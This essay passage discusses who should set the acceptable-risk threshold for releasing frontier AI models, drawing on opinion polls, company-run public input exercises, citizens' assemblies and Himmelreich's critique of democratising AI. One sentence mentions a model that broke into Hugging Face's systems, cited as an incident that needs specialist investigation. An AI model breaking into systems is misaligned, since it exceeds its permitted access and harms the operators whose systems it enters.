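Suppose again that a model would do $200 million of extra damage a year. If a foreign company will release an equally dangerous model in a month regardless, holding back the first one prevents about $17 million of damage. If the company needs two years, the delay prevents $400 million. The sensible threshold can therefore depend on how soon the rival is expected to catch up.

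It doesn't change who should choose the threshold. A legislature can consider the same estimate and, unlike a company, can bind every company in the country. The government can also negotiate with other governments. Competition between domestic developers is therefore a reason for political choice. Foreign competition may justify a looser limit, but only if the claims about it are true, and a company that wants to release its model is a poor judge of that. Khlaaf and Myers West dispute the claims, arguing that rushing insecure models into military systems would give America's adversaries new ways to attack it.

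The speed of AI releases is a more serious difficulty. Britain began its legal review of self-driving cars in 2018 and still has no final safety principles, while OpenAI released two major models between September and November 2026. A parliament could not debate each model, so it would have to vote on general rules in advance and give a regulator the power to apply them within weeks.

### What opinion polls can and can't justify

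In a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. According to Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), expert forecasters put the actual risk at 4,000 times that of flying, which he compares to five Dreamliners crashing every day. AI experts put it at 30,000 times the risk of flying, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

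A legislature would have to decide what "as safe as aviation" means before it could turn the 94 per cent into a threshold. The university gives the risk of flying both as a one-in-30-million chance of death per flight and as about 150 deaths a year. If a billion people each used a chatbot once a day, with a one-in-30-million chance of death per use, about 12,000 people would die a year. Chatbots would then meet the per-use standard but cause about 80 times as many deaths a year as aviation.

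The experts' figure is also ambiguous. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 expected deaths a year, which could mean that about 600,000 people die every year or that everyone has a one-in-13,000 chance of dying together each year. Someone might tolerate one of these more readily than the other, and the survey's headline result can't show which.

Poll results also depend on the options offered. The *AI attitudes report February 2026* from Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, found that Australians' favourite option was a balanced approach that keeps people safe and allows innovation (Minderoo, 2026). When the pollsters offered only minimal or strict rules, 69 per cent chose strict ones. A company could quote the first result and a campaigner the second. The poll had 2,010 respondents and a sampling error of at most 2.2 points, which doesn't account for the effect of the options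 offered. Only 9 per cent had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan.

Given these polls, a developer can't reasonably claim that Australians have accepted the present risk. The polls also give politicians some evidence about whether voters would rather they err by being too strict or too lax, and they give legislatures a good reason to take up the question of acceptable risk. But like the surveys about self-driving cars, they don't show what people would give up for a particular reduction in risk.

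### Public input that companies organise

Several developers have gone beyond polls and asked members of the public to help shape their models. How much influence the public has depends on what the company must do with the result. Ovadya and colleagues describe six "Democracy Levels", from a company that decides alone to one that has given up control of a whole area of decisions. The examples here apply those levels to a threshold for releasing models.

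| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer sets the threshold |
| 1 | Advises when asked | A panel recommends a threshold, and the developer interprets the advice |
| 2 | Writes the decision, subject to a veto under rules fixed in advance | The panel's threshold applies unless the developer uses the agreed veto |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The developer must apply the panel's threshold if that is feasible |
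| 4 | Starts automatically and makes binding decisions | A new panel meets whenever a model reaches a stated capability |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes happen | A system of elected or randomly chosen bodies governs release decisions |

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Researchers merged duplicates, reworded the popular statements as principles and trained an experimental model on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on this method, presents it as a response to evidence that models reflect the values of only a limited part of society. Anthropic later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise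 at Level 1. It would have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the results.

Meta's Community Forums involve longer discussions. In 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, talked in small groups, questioned experts and gave their opinions on how chatbots should behave. Meta intends the forums to be representative, but they only inform its policies and products, so Ovadya and colleagues put them at Level 1 too. Meta does accept binding decisions from its Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts reach Level 4, although the board doesn't represent the public and its broader policy advice isn't binding.

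In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to contribute. It reported that many of the teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, which is a reason to repeat such exercises or to look for values that change more slowly. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants, and the company made some changes where they disagreed. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews the ten-team programme, draws on interviews with some of the teams, and encourages other forms of participation, perhaps organised outside the technology industry.

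These exercises had some effect on how chatbots behave, and a company can reasonably ask its users about that. None of them set the probability of catastrophe at which a developer must hold a model back. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participation organised by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics", and a company that chooses the question, the participants and how to use the answers keeps most of the power.

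### What a citizens' assembly could decide

A government could instead convene a citizens' assembly. France tried this for climate policy in 2019, with 150 people chosen by lot to reflect the population's age, sex, education and place of residence. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that they met for seven sessions over several months and produced 149 proposals, with help from legal and technical experts. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to put the proposals to a referendum, send them to parliament or apply them directly, all "without a filter". Most never took effect in their original form, and the government's 2021 climate law weakened several important ones. The result was therefore nearer Level 1 than the Level 2 or 3 that Macron's promise suggested.

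The participants coped with a technical subject, but some felt that experts were steering them, and activists lobbied them near the venue. An assembly on AI would face the same pressures, probably with better-funded lobbyists.

An assembly would also need a suitable task. Ordinary people can discuss how to compare a small chance of many deaths with a large chance of a few, or how long they would wait for a useful model so that it could be tested more. They can also review afterwards whether a company or regulator kept to the agreed limits. They are poorly equipped to work out why a model broke into Hugging Face's systems, because that requires specialists, quick access to records and sometimes secrecy about flaws that attackers could use. An assembly also could not choose a response during an attack, but it could decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency, such as shutting down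 a model for a week without a court order, and what they must explain later.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) makes a similar division for AI in public spaces. Residents would have power over the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would work within them. The paper answers complaints about cost by arguing that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and that spending on consultation should depend on how dangerous the AI system is. It concedes that organised interests can capture the bodies that would give residents this power.

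### Himmelreich's case for better administration

Himmelreich, who wanted political philosophy to guide self-driving cars, objects in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand for wider participation doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and consumes resources in ways that cause injustice. He also thinks it produces moral blind spots of its own and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

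*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out Himmelreich's argument about legitimacy. Participation is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a shared system of cooperation could justify it, but Himmelreich thinks AI creates none of these. For example, a court that uses software to help with sentencing was already coercive, and the software adds no new kind of coercion.

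Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts now depend on it. They also deny that anyone can separate a system's effects from those of the society that uses it. Their reply relies on a rather loose idea of coercion, since a bank's use of software doesn't force its customers to do anything the way a tax does. But Himmelreich's argument fits a sentencing tool much better than a model that could help cause a catastrophe, which could affect everyone, including people who never deal with an institution that uses the model.

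His objection about duplication is also weaker here. A city that has a road-safety regulator may not need a new forum on robotaxis, but frontier AI has no equivalent regulator with a settled level of acceptable risk. The objection about resources is more convincing. People with little money or free time find it hardest to attend meetings, so adding meetings can give more influence to people who have plenty of both. France paid its participants and compensated them for lost income, which helps, but a government could hardly do this for every decision about every model.

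Others share his concern about the burden on citizens. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* prefers indirect democratic oversight, with ways for people to contest an AI system's decisions about them. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) answers eight common arguments against democratising AI, but accepts that it may have real drawbacks.

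Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This supports the charge against developers, because it still keeps the decision under public control. For frontier AI, the legislature could vote on the baseline, the burden of proof and the treatment of irreversible risks, then give a regulator its mandate. The regulator would publish its reasons and answer to elected representatives. An assembly convened from time to time could advise it on how much risk to accept, and the regulator could be required to follow that advice or explain publicly why it had not.

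A regulator of this kind would still depend on developers for much of its information. It would need the power to inspect unreleased models and enough skilled staff to understand the results. Otherwise, developers would continue to decide how much risk the public faced.
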